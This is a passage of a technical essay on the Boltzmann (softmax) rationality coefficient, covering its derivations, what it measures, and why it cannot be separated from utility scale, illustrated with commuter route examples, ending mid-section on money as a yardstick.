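# The Boltzmann rationality coefficient as a one-number scale of how rational an agent is

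## The softmax choice rule and its rationality coefficient

The softmax choice rule is a formula for predicting what people choose when they tend towards better options but do not always take the best one. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists all use it. Economists mostly call it "logit", and computer scientists often call it "Boltzmann". The formula has one adjustable number, written β here, which sets how strongly the chooser favours better options over worse ones. At zero the choices are random, and as β grows the chooser gets closer to always picking the best option, so many researchers call β the chooser's degree of rationality. The formula alone does not establish whether β measures rationality.

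Take a commuter with two routes to work, a main road and a back road. Each route has a utility, a single number for how much the commuter values it once time, tolls, scenery and everything else have gone in. The difference between the two numbers is the utility gap. Suppose the main road is better by 1. A perfect maximiser would take it every day. The softmax rule instead gives every option a a probability proportional to exp(βu(a)), where u(a) is its utility:

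P(a) = exp(βu(a)) / Σ exp(βu(b))

The sum runs over all the options b, so the probabilities add up to 1. With two options, the probability of choosing the better one is 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)), and the odds in its favour are exp(β × gap). The chance of taking the better route depends on β and the gap as follows.

| β | gap of 0.1 | gap of 1 | gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
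| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.95 | above 0.99 |

With a gap of 1, the commuter takes the main road half the time at β = 0, 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. As β goes to infinity, this share approaches 100%.

For any positive β, the more utility a mistake would lose, the less often the agent makes it. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, call these "cost-proportional errors". Applying the formula to people assumes that their mistakes follow this pattern. A commuter who daydreams one morning in ten and takes whichever road comes up, whatever the stakes, does not fit the formula at any value of β.

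A negative β favours worse options. At β = −3 and a utility gap of 1, the commuter takes the back road 95% of the time. There is little randomness in these choices, which follow the utilities as closely as at β = 3 but in the opposite direction. Most authors exclude negative values, which puts random choice at the bottom of the scale. But people can do worse than random, for instance when they are firmly wrong about which road is quicker.

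With three or more options, raising β always raises the probability of the best option but does not always lower the probability of every other one. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) proves this in general. Suppose three routes have utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0. At β = 0 the middle route gets a third of the trips. At β = 1 it gets 37%, because the commuter has begun to avoid the worst route and some of those trips go to the second-best. At β = 5 it gets 27%. So an observer who sees someone take the second-best option more often cannot conclude that the person has become less discriminating.

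### Sequences of decisions

When driving across a city, a turn that looks harmless can be a bad choice because of where it leads. Reinforcement learning, the study of how computer agents learn to act for reward, has terms for such problems. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the standard definitions. A state is the agent's situation, such as the driver's position. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each state. A reward is a number attached to each step, lower for a traffic jam than for an open road. The return is the total reward over the whole journey, usually with later rewards discounted. The action value of a turn is the return the driver can expect after making it. The optimal action value, written Q*, is the expected return if the driver makes the best choices from then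 on.

One way to extend the softmax rule is to apply it afresh at every junction, with Q* in the place of utility:

P(a in state s) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, b))

Oddly, this driver can err at any junction but compares the turns as though no further errors were coming. The errors also accumulate over a trip. If β is 3 and the wrong turn at each of ten junctions is worth 1 less than the right one, the driver gets each junction right 95% of the time but completes the whole trip without error only about 62% of the time.

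The other way is to treat a whole trajectory, the complete sequence of states and actions, as a single choice. Its probability is proportional to exp(β × return), so trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its return.

The action-value and trajectory versions can make different predictions about the same driver. Suppose a left turn leads to a single road home, a right turn leads to a junction with two roads home, and all three journeys have the same return. The two turns have equal action values, so the action-value version predicts a right turn with probability 1/2. The trajectory version gives each journey probability 1/3, and two of the three begin with a right turn, so it predicts a right turn with probability 2/3. This difference is the same for every β. A β fitted with one version is therefore not strictly the same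 quantity as a β fitted with the other.

The trajectory version also has a problem when outcomes depend on chance. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out that a person cannot select a whole trajectory in advance if its later steps depend on events outside their control, such as whether a traffic light is green. They return to modeling choices step by step, but replace Q* with a "soft" action value that accounts for the agent's own later randomness and adds a bonus for its entropy, a measure of how widely the later choices spread. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, interprets this bonus as the value of being able to choose at all. When outcomes don't depend on chance and the entropy bonus has a weight of 1/β, the soft version gives the same probabilities as the trajectory version.

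### Where the rule came from and what it is for

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace the idea behind the softmax choice rule to Thurstone in 1927 and Luce in 1959. Their work grew out of psychology experiments in which people judged which of two lights or two sounds was more intense. People's judgments were reliable when the difference was large but erratic when it was small. Under Luce's ratio rule, the probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options.

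Goeree and colleagues explain that that rule does not work well with payoffs. It breaks down when a payoff is negative, and it gives different answers when the same amount is added to every payoff. With payoffs of 1 and 2, the better option gets 67% of the choices, but with payoffs of 11 and 12 it gets 52%, although the gap is the same. Putting the payoffs into an exponential fixes both problems, since only the gap then matters, and allows for a coefficient that controls the noise. Economists were using this logit form by the 1970s to study, among other things, how commuters choose their routes.

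McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) applied the rule to game theory in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, where each player responds noisily to the others' noisy play. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) applied it to optimal action values in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied it to trajectories in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to model how people drive. In a companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), they trained their model on more than 100,000 miles of driving by over 25 taxi drivers. The model could infer a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, or the destination itself from a partly finished trip.

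These last papers belong to inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. To do this, the observer needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how reward produces behaviour. If the observer assumes perfect optimality, a single wrong turn rules out the driver's true reward. Under the softmax rule, the wrong turn is only evidence against that reward, and β determines how strong the evidence is. Suppose an observer thinks a driver is equally likely to prefer the fast road by 1 or the scenic road by 1, and then sees the driver take the scenic road once. The probability that the driver prefers the scenic road rises from 50% to 73% if the observer assumes β = 1, and to 95% if the observer assumes β = 3.

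Preference learning uses comparisons instead of demonstrations. A person picks the better of two outputs, such as two chatbot answers, and an algorithm fits a reward function to many such choices. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that comparisons are much easier to give than demonstrations and do not require the person to be good at the task. The formula is the commuter's two-option rule, with the rewards of the two outputs replacing the utilities of the two roads. Developers of large language models use this method to align their systems with human preferences, but they seldom measure β. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, report that practitioners typically treat it as a fixed constant, and Ghosal and colleagues found that much earlier work leaves it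 out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1.

In behavioural game theory, which studies how people actually play games, the experimenter usually sets the payoffs, records the play and looks for the β that fits best. Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, gives the best-fitting value for a well-known set of two-player experiments as 1.05. Noti also hid one payoff of a game at a time and used the rule to estimate it from the players' choices. These estimates were closer to the truth than those from a method that assumed fully rational play.

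Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning commonly assume a value of β so that they can infer the utilities, while game theorists commonly take the utilities as given and estimate β.

### What a scale of rationality requires

Researchers in all of these fields now use the name. In *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality*, Golman (2011) describes the coefficient as "interpretable as the player's degree of rationality". Ghosal and colleagues use it to capture "how good of an optimizer the human is". *Impact of Attitude and Bounded Rationality on Collective Behavioral Transitions* (2026), which simulates how behaviour spreads through a population, also treats β as a measure of rationality but acknowledges that the terminology varies.

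Papers use different names for β, and some imply less than "rationality coefficient" does. Wright and Leyton-Brown call it a precision and define it as sensitivity to differences in utility. Ramachandran and Amir define it as the observer's degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose well, which is partly a fact about the observer. Skalse and Abate call it a temperature, although in physics and in most other papers the temperature is 1/β, so a high temperature means noisy choice.

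Helzner gives the most careful case for treating the coefficient as a degree of something. The coefficient, β, runs from random choice at zero to strict maximisation at infinity, and a higher value always shifts the odds towards the better option. Those three properties are enough to order different values of β for one agent with one fixed set of utilities. Calling β a scale of rationality is a much stronger claim, because people use such a scale to compare different agents, or one agent on different occasions. Those comparisons would require β to have comparable units, be recoverable from behaviour, stay stable for one agent across tasks, and rank agents by how well they choose.

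Because β multiplies utility, its size depends on the units of utility. If the main road saves ten minutes and the commuter takes it 73% of the time, β is 0.1 when utility is measured in minutes saved and 6 when it is measured in hours, even though the commuter's behavior is the same. Likewise, the value of 1.05 in Noti's paper is per unit of payoff in those experiments. Helzner handles the problem by setting the utility of the best outcome to 1 and the worst to 0, but even then supports comparisons only within a single study design.

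Recovering β from behaviour is also difficult because an observer sees choices but not utilities. A commuter who takes the main road 73% of the time might have a β of 1 and a utility gap of 1, or a β of 2 and a utility gap of one half. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would narrow it to one value. β is identifiable when the utilities are known and not all equal. Ghosal and colleagues use this fact by giving people a known reward to pursue before trying to learn an unknown one, but observers outside the laboratory are not given the utilities.

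A trait should also be stable. If someone's β is high when they compare two finished routes and low when they have to drive one, it describes the person and the task together. Ghosal and colleagues expect this difference, since demonstrating a behaviour is often harder than judging it. Horter and colleagues go further and give each comparison its own β, which is lower where a language model judges that the person's answer probably reflects a cognitive bias. That may well be a sensible way to weight evidence, but a number that changes from one answer to the next is hardly a measure of how rational the person is.

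For one agent with fixed utilities and options, the average utility of its choices never falls as β rises. Pitis states the matching result for returns over a sequence of decisions. Across agents, a higher β doesn't guarantee better choices. Two commuters with the same β can pick the best route at very different rates, because the differences in utility between routes are large for one and small for the other. A commuter who misreads the map in the same way every morning can also be perfectly consistent and wrong every time, a failure of rationality that isn't caused by noise.

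## What the coefficient means under each derivation of the rule

The softmax rule follows from at least five different sets of assumptions. β multiplies utility in all of them, but it can represent the spread of a random error, a constant that the axioms do not determine, the utility an agent gives up per unit of information, what an observer knows, or how much practice the agent has had. Only some of these are facts about the agent, so the case for calling β a degree of rationality depends on which derivation applies.

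### Noise added to utility

Economists usually derive the rule from random utility. Each morning the commuter adds a new, independent random term to each road's utility and takes the road with the higher total. The terms follow the Gumbel (extreme-value) distribution, in which the probability of a term below x is exp(−exp(−βx)). It looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The difference between two such terms follows a logistic distribution, so the commuter takes the better road with exactly the probability that the softmax rule gives. The result holds for any number of options.

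Here β is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. EPFL's lecture slides *Mixture Models* give the variance of each noise term as π²/(6β²), so the standard deviation is about 1.28/β. The noise on each road has a standard deviation of 1.28 at β = 1, which is larger than a utility gap of 1, and 0.43 at β = 3.

Matějka and McKay remark in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that there is no clear economic or psychological reason for the noise to follow a Gumbel distribution. But Pitis cites a 1977 result by Yellott that, with three or more options and independent noise from a single distribution, only Gumbel noise produces the softmax rule. If a person's errors follow a normal distribution instead, β describes them only approximately. Pitis suggests that Gumbel noise might arise from repeatedly taking the maximum of noisy estimates, which can produce errors with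 roughly this distribution.

The meaning of β also depends on where the noise comes from. If it comes from the commuter misjudging how good each road is from day to day, β measures the precision of the commuter's judgment, which is reasonable to count as part of rationality. But the random term may instead be real value that the analyst cannot see. The choice probabilities are the same in this case, but β reflects the analyst's ignorance. Suppose only the back road has a petrol station, and the commuter takes it whenever the tank is low. This commuter makes the best choice every day. If the analyst starts recording the fuel gauge, the unexplained variation shrinks and the estimate of β goes up, although the commuter has not changed.

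### Axioms about choice

Luce's derivation starts from the independence of irrelevant alternatives and involves no noise. The condition is that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. The daydreaming commuter, who takes the best road nine mornings in ten and a random one otherwise, violates it. With two roads, the odds of the best road against the other are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. If a third road opens that is worse than both, the odds between the first two become 28 to 1.

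If the condition holds, we can choose any option as a reference and define the strength of every other option as its odds against the reference. These strengths are the same on every menu, and since probabilities must add up to 1, Luce's ratio rule follows. The rule does not yet specify how strength relates to utility.

Pitis supplies the connection with two further conditions. The odds between two actions must depend only on the difference in their action values, and a better action must always be more probable than a worse one. Step 1 of the proof of Theorem 3.1 shows that these conditions force the exponential. Take three roads worth 2, 1 and 0, and suppose the commuter chooses the best over the middle one at odds of 3 to 1. The middle road beats the worst by the same gap, so those odds are also 3 to 1. Multiplying the two gives the odds of the best against the worst, which must be 9 to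 1. Doubling the gap has squared the odds. In general, if ψ(d) is the odds at a gap of d, then

ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂)

The only strictly increasing functions with this property are the exponentials ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β > 0. In the example, β is log 3, or about 1.1.

The argument needs at least three actions because it multiplies odds through a middle road that links the other two. With only two roads, the odds can follow any increasing curve as the gap grows, as long as swapping the roads inverts the odds. If the odds are 3 to 1 at a gap of 1, they could be 4 to 1 or 100 to 1 at a gap of 2 without breaking any condition. This matters for preference learning, in which people mostly compare two outputs at a time. Pitis acknowledges that softmax is a natural choice there but that the axioms do not require it.

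The rest of the theorem concerns how much a set of options is worth. Pitis assumes that the agent follows ordinary expected utility theory when chance decides the outcome, and that its preferences among plans are consistent over time. The crucial extra assumption, which Pitis calls Value IIA, is that the probability of choosing an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action disappeared. Together with the other conditions, it fixes the loss at −(1/β) log(1 − p) for an action with probability p. Adding up these losses as the menu grows gives the value of the whole menu:

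V = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(a))

This equals the average action value plus 1/β times the entropy of the choice. The axioms therefore imply the entropy bonus, which other derivations assume. Conversely, an agent that satisfies the formulas for some positive β also satisfies the axioms.

Value IIA is a strong assumption, as Pitis says. Suppose two roads are equally good and β is 1. According to the formula, closing one road lowers the value of the commuter's options by 0.69. Under ordinary expected utility there would be no loss, because the other road is just as good. Pitis concedes that the theorem assumes this value of having a choice and does not explain it.

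β enters the proof as the constant that the equation for ψ leaves undetermined. Pitis states plainly that no axiomatization determines it. The axioms do require a single choice rule in every state, so β is the same throughout the agent's decisions, but that is an assumption and not a discovery about agents. Pitis also offers the axioms as advice for designing artificial agents, whereas Luce wanted to describe people. For a designer β is simply a setting. For a person the axioms show at most that some β exists if the person obeys them, which people often do not when options are near-duplicates.

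### The price of information and control

A third group of derivations treats imperfect choice as the best response to a cost. The agent starts with a default policy, p₀, which is how it would behave without any thought or effort. Departing from the default is costly, and the agent chooses the probabilities p that maximise

Σ p(a)u(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log(p(a)/p₀(a))

The first sum is average utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure from information theory of how far p has moved from p₀. The solution is a softmax rule weighted by the default:

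P(a) = p₀(a) exp(βu(a)) / Σ p₀(b) exp(βu(b))

If the default is to choose uniformly at random, p₀ cancels, leaving the ordinary softmax rule. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) derives the cost term from three assumptions: effort depends only on probabilities, the effort of successive steps adds up, and less probable outcomes take more effort to bring about.

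Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe β as the exchange rate between information and utility. Suppose β is 1, the main road is better by 1, and the commuter picks a road at random by default. Choosing the main road 73% of the time instead of 50% adds 0.23 to average utility, but the information this takes subtracts 0.11. Going from 73% to 95% would add another 0.22, but the extra information would subtract another 0.38. So the commuter stops at 73%, the figure the softmax rule gives.

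On this account, the commuter behaves optimally at every positive β. A low β means that information or control requires a lot of resources, and a commuter who therefore uses little of it is no less rational than one who uses a lot because it requires few. β is closer to a measure of resources than of rationality, and Ortega and Braun call it a resource parameter.

The default matters as much as β does. The table gives the share of trips that commuters with different habits take on the main road, which is better by 1.

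| Main road's share by habit | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 69% |
| 50% | 73% | 95% |
| 90% | 96% | above 99% |

An analyst who ignores habit and fits the ordinary softmax rule will get the wrong β. Suppose two commuters both have a β of 1 and differ only in habit. The one whose habit favours the back road will seem to have a β of −1.2 and look perverse, while the one whose habit favours the main road will seem to have a β of 3.2 and look highly rational. At β = 0 the agent follows its default, which could be an excellent one, so zero on the scale does not have to mean random choice.

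The cost can have different sources. In Mattsson and Weibull's *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes* (2000), the decision maker knows which outcome to aim for but needs effort to avoid mistakes in carrying it out. In Matějka and McKay's model, the decision maker does not know the payoffs and chooses how much to learn about them and which questions to ask, at a cost of 1/β per unit of information. The result is the ordinary softmax rule if the options look alike beforehand; otherwise, prior beliefs shift the choice towards options that looked promising at the start. The size of this shift also depends on 1/β, so changing β can also change the weights that serve as the default.

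Ortega and Braun argue that an agent's choices can fit the formula without the agent working out the best trade-off between utility and effort. This answers an old objection to models of this kind, that finding the best trade-off is harder than finding the best option, so an agent too limited to find the best option could hardly find the trade-off. In their account, the agent can search at random until its resources run out, and an observer will find that its choices fit the formula. Ortega and colleagues give a search procedure that reproduces the formula exactly. An option comes to mind with its default probability. The agent always accepts it if it is as good as the best attainable option, and otherwise accepts it with probability exp(−β × shortfall) or draws again. A higher β therefore makes the agent stricter. With a shortfall of 1, the commuter settles for the back road 37% of the times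 it comes to mind at β = 1, and 5% of the times at β = 3. In a simulation with a million options, the number that the agent inspected grew roughly in proportion to β, while each further increase in effort added less utility.

When β is derived from limits on deliberation, it can vary from one occasion to the next. Ortega and Braun connect their formula to a common model in psychology, in which evidence for two options accumulates until it reaches a threshold, and show that β is then proportional to the time the decision takes. A commuter in a hurry would have a lower β than the same commuter with ten minutes to spare. They also allow β to change with the set of options and to differ between the decisions in a sequence. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that their central assumption, that all the limits on an agent's deliberation can be condensed into one number, is a simplification. If memory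 limits one task and time limits another, β need not be the same for both.

### What an observer knows

The same mathematics can describe an observer's knowledge without describing the agent's decision process. Under the principle of maximum entropy, someone with incomplete information should adopt the most spread-out probabilities consistent with what they know. Matějka and McKay credit the physicist Jaynes with connecting this principle to the exponential formula in 1957.

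Suppose three roads have utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0, and an analyst knows only that the commuter's trips have an average utility of 0.757. Many patterns of driving fit that average. For example, the commuter could take the best road 75.7% of the time and the worst road otherwise. Maximum entropy instead gives the three roads 46%, 37% and 17% of the trips, because these are the most even shares with the right average. They are also the softmax probabilities for β = 1.

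In this calculation, β is the multiplier that makes the model's average utility match the known average. For a fixed set of options, it carries the same information as the average utility, so it measures how well the agent did on average but not how the agent decides. If the analyst knows only the average, β would be 1 both for a commuter who chooses by softmax and for the one who never takes the middle road.

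Ortega and Braun point out that their formula can describe either an observer who makes an estimate by maximising entropy given a known average utility, or an agent that makes a choice by maximising utility with a limited capacity for information. The two problems are easy to confuse because they have the same solution. Ziebart and colleagues presented their trajectory model as a maximum-entropy method, but later authors often describe the same formula as a model of human irrationality. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, for instance, begins with the maximum-entropy problem and then adds β to represent different distances from optimality. The maximum-entropy derivation does not itself justify this use of β, because it contains no assumption about why an agent falls short of optimality. Researchers who use maximum entropy to measure goal-directedness face the same problem.

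### Experience

Game theorists also interpret β in terms of learning. McKelvey and Palfrey expected players to estimate their strategies' payoffs more precisely as they gained experience of a game. Compte (2025) takes up this idea in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, treating β as a measure of accuracy that stands in for experience.

A new commuter who has driven each of two roads four times knows only roughly which is quicker. After sixteen trips on each, the random error in the averages is half as large. If β is inversely proportional to that error, as in the random-utility derivation, it has doubled. The commuter may have reasoned flawlessly from the start but had too little evidence. β rose because the commuter learned more about these two roads, and it will start low again in a new city.

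Compte makes β depend on the game. The procedure starts at β = 0 and raises β in small steps, letting the players adjust to one another each time. It stops when their play no longer settles down, because Compte reasons that players cannot sharpen their estimates while everyone else's behaviour keeps shifting. In one game with four actions, Compte varies only the payoff a player gets for choosing the first action against an opponent who chooses the fourth. When this payoff is 0.49, play remains stable however high β goes. When it is 0.5, with the same players, the process stops at a β of 3.02, and at 0.9 it stops at 2.42. Compte therefore does not expect one value of β to hold across games and does not regard β as a characteristic of the players.

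### Why a higher coefficient can still mean better choices

The best argument for treating β as a scale holds whichever derivation is used. With the task and rewards fixed, raising β never makes a softmax agent do worse on average. For a single choice, the rate at which average utility rises with β equals the variance of the agent's utility, which cannot be negative. For example, if the agent chooses among three roads worth 1, 0.8 and 0, its average utility is 0.60 at β = 0, 0.76 at β = 1 and 0.94 at β = 5.

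Pitis's Proposition 4.3 extends the result to sequences of decisions. It applies to any problem with finitely many states and actions, fixed rewards and a discount factor below 1, and it concerns the actual return, without the entropy bonus. The proof is short. Let J be a policy's actual return and H its total discounted entropy. The agent's policy at each β is the one that maximises J + H/β. Compare the policies for β = 1 and β = 3:

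- At β = 1 the first policy is at least as good, so J₁ + H₁ ≥ J₃ + H₃.
- At β = 3 the other policy is at least as good, so J₃ + H₃/3 ≥ J₁ + H₁/3.

Adding the two inequalities gives H₁ ≥ H₃, so the policy for β = 1 is at least as random as the one for β = 3. The second inequality then gives J₃ − J₁ ≥ (H₁ − H₃)/3 ≥ 0. The same steps work for any two positive values of β.

Pitis also shows that, with n actions and a discount factor of γ, the agent's return falls short of the best possible by at most log(n) / (β(1 − γ)). A high β therefore guarantees a small shortfall in absolute terms, as long as the units of reward are fixed. This guarantee supports using β as a scale of rationality, and it holds whatever the reason for the agent's randomness.

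The result holds for the soft version of the softmax policy, in which the agent allows for its own later randomness and values entropy, but it fails for the version based on optimal action values. Suppose a left turn leads straight home and is worth 0.5, while a right turn leads to a district with 101 streets, one worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. The optimal action value of the right turn is 1, since it is calculated as if the driver will find the good street. At β = 0 the driver turns right half the time, and the average return is 0.25. At β = 2 the driver turns right 73% of the time but finds the good street on only 7% of those trips, so the average return falls to 0.18. The return falls because the driver turns right more often but still chooses among the streets too randomly to benefit. Under the soft version, the average return rises steadily, from about 0.01 near β = 0 to 0.08 at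 β = 2. It starts lower because the entropy bonus favors the right turn, which leads to many streets.

*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) uses a third version, in which the action values account for the agent's own noisy policy. The paper notes that more than one policy can satisfy this definition at the same β, so β alone may not determine the return. Pitis's proof does not cover this version either, since it relies on the policy being the best trade-off between return and entropy.

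The condition on discounting matters too. Pitis gives an example with a safe action that has a reward of 10 and halves the value of the future, and a risky one that has a reward of −25 and doubles it. A perfect maximiser never takes the risky action and gets a value of 20. Below a β of about 0.38, the soft agent's equations have no finite solution, because the agent takes the risky action too often.

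The result also doesn't allow comparisons between agents who differ in anything besides β. In the table of habits, the commuter with a β of 1 and a good habit takes the better road 96% of the time, while the one with a β of 3 and a bad habit takes it 69% of the time. The result also requires the utilities in the formula to be the options' actual utilities. If a commuter has misread the map and thinks the back road is better by 1, raising β from 1 to 3 cuts the main road's share from 27% to 5%.

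Pitis remarks that the proof works for any convex penalty, not only for entropy. Many other families of noisy choosers therefore have a coefficient with the same property, and the proof gives no way to convert one family's coefficient into another's. The daydreaming commuter, for example, is not a softmax agent. The commuter takes the better of two roads 95% of the time, however much better it is, which corresponds to a β of 29 when the gap in value between the roads is 0.1, 2.9 when it is 1 and 0.98 when it is 3. A softmax agent with a β of 2.9 would choose the better road more often than the commuter when the gap is 3 and less often when it is 0.1, so neither ranks above the other.

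## Why behaviour alone does not separate the coefficient from the utility scale

β and utility enter the softmax rule only as a product. If we divide β by any positive number k and multiply every utility by k, each term exp(βu(a)) keeps its value, and so does every choice probability. A commuter with a β of 2 and a utility gap of 1 takes the better road 88% of the time. So does a commuter with a β of 1 and a gap of 2. The first is more sensitive to small differences and the second has more at stake, but their trips look the same.

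Collecting more trips doesn't separate β from the utility gap. Suppose an analyst records 100 trips, 88 of them on the main road. The estimate of β × gap is log(88/12), or about 2.0, with a standard error of about 0.3. After 10,000 trips in the same proportions, the standard error is 0.03. The analyst now knows the product almost exactly, but any positive values of β and the gap that multiply to 2 still fit the record equally well.

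Choices among three or more options reveal the ratios of the utility gaps between them, but not the size of those gaps. The logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over another (the log-odds) equals β times the utility gap between them. If the log-odds are 2 for the best road against the middle one and 1 for the middle road against the worst, the first gap is twice the second, whatever β is. Because log-odds have no units, β has units of one over utility.

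This makes it hard to read β as a degree of rationality. Suppose a neighbour takes the main road 73% of the time and a commuter takes it 88% of the time, which are log-odds of 1 and 2. The commuter could have twice the neighbour's β with the same utility gap between the routes, or have the same β but dislike traffic twice as much. The same problem arises when one person's behaviour changes. On the morning of a job interview, the commuter may take the main road more reliably, either from paying closer attention or because being late would matter more. An analyst will infer a higher β if they hold the utilities fixed, or a larger utility gap if they hold β fixed.

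If β is positive, the product of β and utility is enough to predict the commuter's next trip and to work out which road the commuter prefers. The split between the two matters when we compare people or occasions.

Long sequences of decisions have the same ambiguity. If we multiply every reward by k, every return grows by the same factor. The best continuation is still the best, so the optimal action values grow by k too, and dividing β by k restores the original behaviour. The soft version takes one more step, because its entropy bonus also depends on β. After both changes, the soft value of a state becomes

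(k/β) log Σ exp((β/k) × kQ(a)) = k × (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(a))

which is k times what it was. The reward and the bonus have grown together, and the driver makes the same turns with the same probabilities. Watching the driver in several cities changes nothing, since one value of k works in all of them.

Comparing the stakes at different junctions depends on assuming that β is the same at each. If a driver makes the correct turn 73% of the time at one junction and 95% of the time at another, the log-odds are about 1 and 3. With a single β, the second turn matters about three times as much as the first, but the two could matter equally if β is about three times as high at the second junction.

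### Recovering both in a game

In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) try to recover the rewards and β together in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player responds by softmax to the other's actual play, with the same β. Earlier methods for this problem required the analyst to know β in advance. Virk and colleagues point out that an analyst who doesn't know β cannot tell a highly rational player in a low-stakes game from a highly irrational player in a high-stakes one.

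Their method begins with the log-odds. For each action, the log-odds against some reference action equal β times the difference in expected payoff. They assume that the payoff is a weighted sum of known features of the moves, with unknown weights θ. Averaging the features over the opponent's observed play turns each log-odds into a linear equation in the weights. Together the equations are

Xθ = (1/β)y

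where X holds the differences in features and y holds the log-odds. If one player has m actions and the other has n, there are m + n − 2 equations. The scale ambiguity is easy to see in this form, because multiplying θ and 1/β by the same number leaves the equation true.

To remove it, Virk and colleagues assume that they know the length of θ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and set it to 1. Their Theorem 4.4 then gives the conditions under which exactly one pair of θ and β fits the players' true choice probabilities:

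- **Rank.** X must have full column rank, so that any change in the weights changes at least one predicted log-odds. This fails if there are more features than equations, or if two features always rise and fall together in the observed play.
- **Non-uniformity.** At least one player must choose some actions more often than others, so that y is not zero.

The second condition follows from the first. If θ has length 1 and X has full rank, neither Xθ nor y can be zero. The second condition is still a useful warning, because uniform play can give no information about β. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Each side has the same expected payoff, so softmax players show heads half the time at every β, and even an analyst who knows the stakes learns nothing about β from their play.

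When the conditions hold, ordinary least squares estimates the product βθ, and dividing the length of that estimate by the assumed length of θ gives β. Suppose there are two features and the estimate of βθ is (3, 4), which has length 5. If θ has length 1, then β is 5 and the weights are 0.6 and 0.8. The players' choices are equally consistent with a θ of length 10, which gives a β of 0.5 and weights of 6 and 8.

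Virk and colleagues state what happens when the assumed length is wrong. In terms of the temperature, 1/β, the relation is

estimated temperature ≈ true temperature × (assumed length / true length)

so the error passes straight through. They checked this in simulated games with 20 actions per player, 8 features, a true length of 5 and a true temperature of 2. As they varied the assumed length from a tenth of the true value to ten times it, the estimated temperature rose in proportion, as the formula predicts. That is a hundredfold range of β for the same players. The relative weights of the features stayed accurate throughout.

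Another simulation compared the paper's method with one that takes the temperature as given. The true temperature was again 2, the weights had length 1, and each method used 10,000 samples of play.

| Method | Temperature | Error in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Virk and colleagues | estimated | 0.12 |
| Earlier method | 2 (correct) | 0.14 |
| Earlier method | 1 | 0.50 |
| Earlier method | 4 | 1.04 |

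The large errors are almost entirely errors of scale. Assuming half the true temperature halves the weights, which by itself produces an error of 0.5, and assuming double the temperature doubles them, which produces an error of 1. The new method avoids these errors because the experimenters gave it the true length of the weights, which fixes the scale just as well as the true temperature does. An analyst who doesn't know how noisy the players' play is can therefore use the method, but only if they know how strong the players' preferences are.

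### Fixing the unit

Analysts rarely know the length of θ, so in practice they set it by convention, and β then depends on the units of the features. Suppose a commuter's choices give a βθ of 0.1 per minute of travel and 1 per pound of tolls. The length of βθ is about 1.0, so if θ is set to length 1, β is also about 1.0. If the analyst measures travel time in hours, the first number becomes 6, and both the length and β rise to about 6.1. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) explicitly shrink their features to a maximum length of 1 and increase β by the same factor. This loses no generality because the choice probabilities stay the same.

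Helzner's convention sets the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. This removes the arbitrary choice of units, but it makes β depend on which options are available. Suppose a commuter has a β of 3 and chooses among roads worth 1, 0.8 and 0. If a terrible fourth road opens, worth −1 on the old scale, the range doubles and β becomes 6, although the commuter chooses among the first three roads exactly as before. When comparing two people, the convention assumes that the distance from worst to best is the same for both, so someone who cares intensely which road they take will seem more rational than someone who hardly minds.

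An experimenter can calibrate β on a task with a known reward, as Ghosal and colleagues did, rather than rely on a convention. If someone is told that one route in a driving game earns 1 point more than another, and chooses it 88% of the time, β is 2 per point. If the same person later shows log-odds of 3 between two routes whose rewards are unknown, the experimenter can infer a gap of 1.5 points. This requires β to be the same in both tasks and the person to care about the points. The experimenter can decide how many points a route earns but not how much a point matters to the player, and someone bored by the game will have a low β per point for that reason alone.

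### Money as a yardstick

Money has the advantage that people already care about it. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) consider a planner who must divide a burden among people with private costs. Their example is a grid operator who pays households to move their heating or laundry to other hours. Households may find it hard to put a price on the inconvenience, so the operator asks them to compare two options at a time. They model a household's utility as its payment minus its cost, and its choices with the two-option softmax rule.

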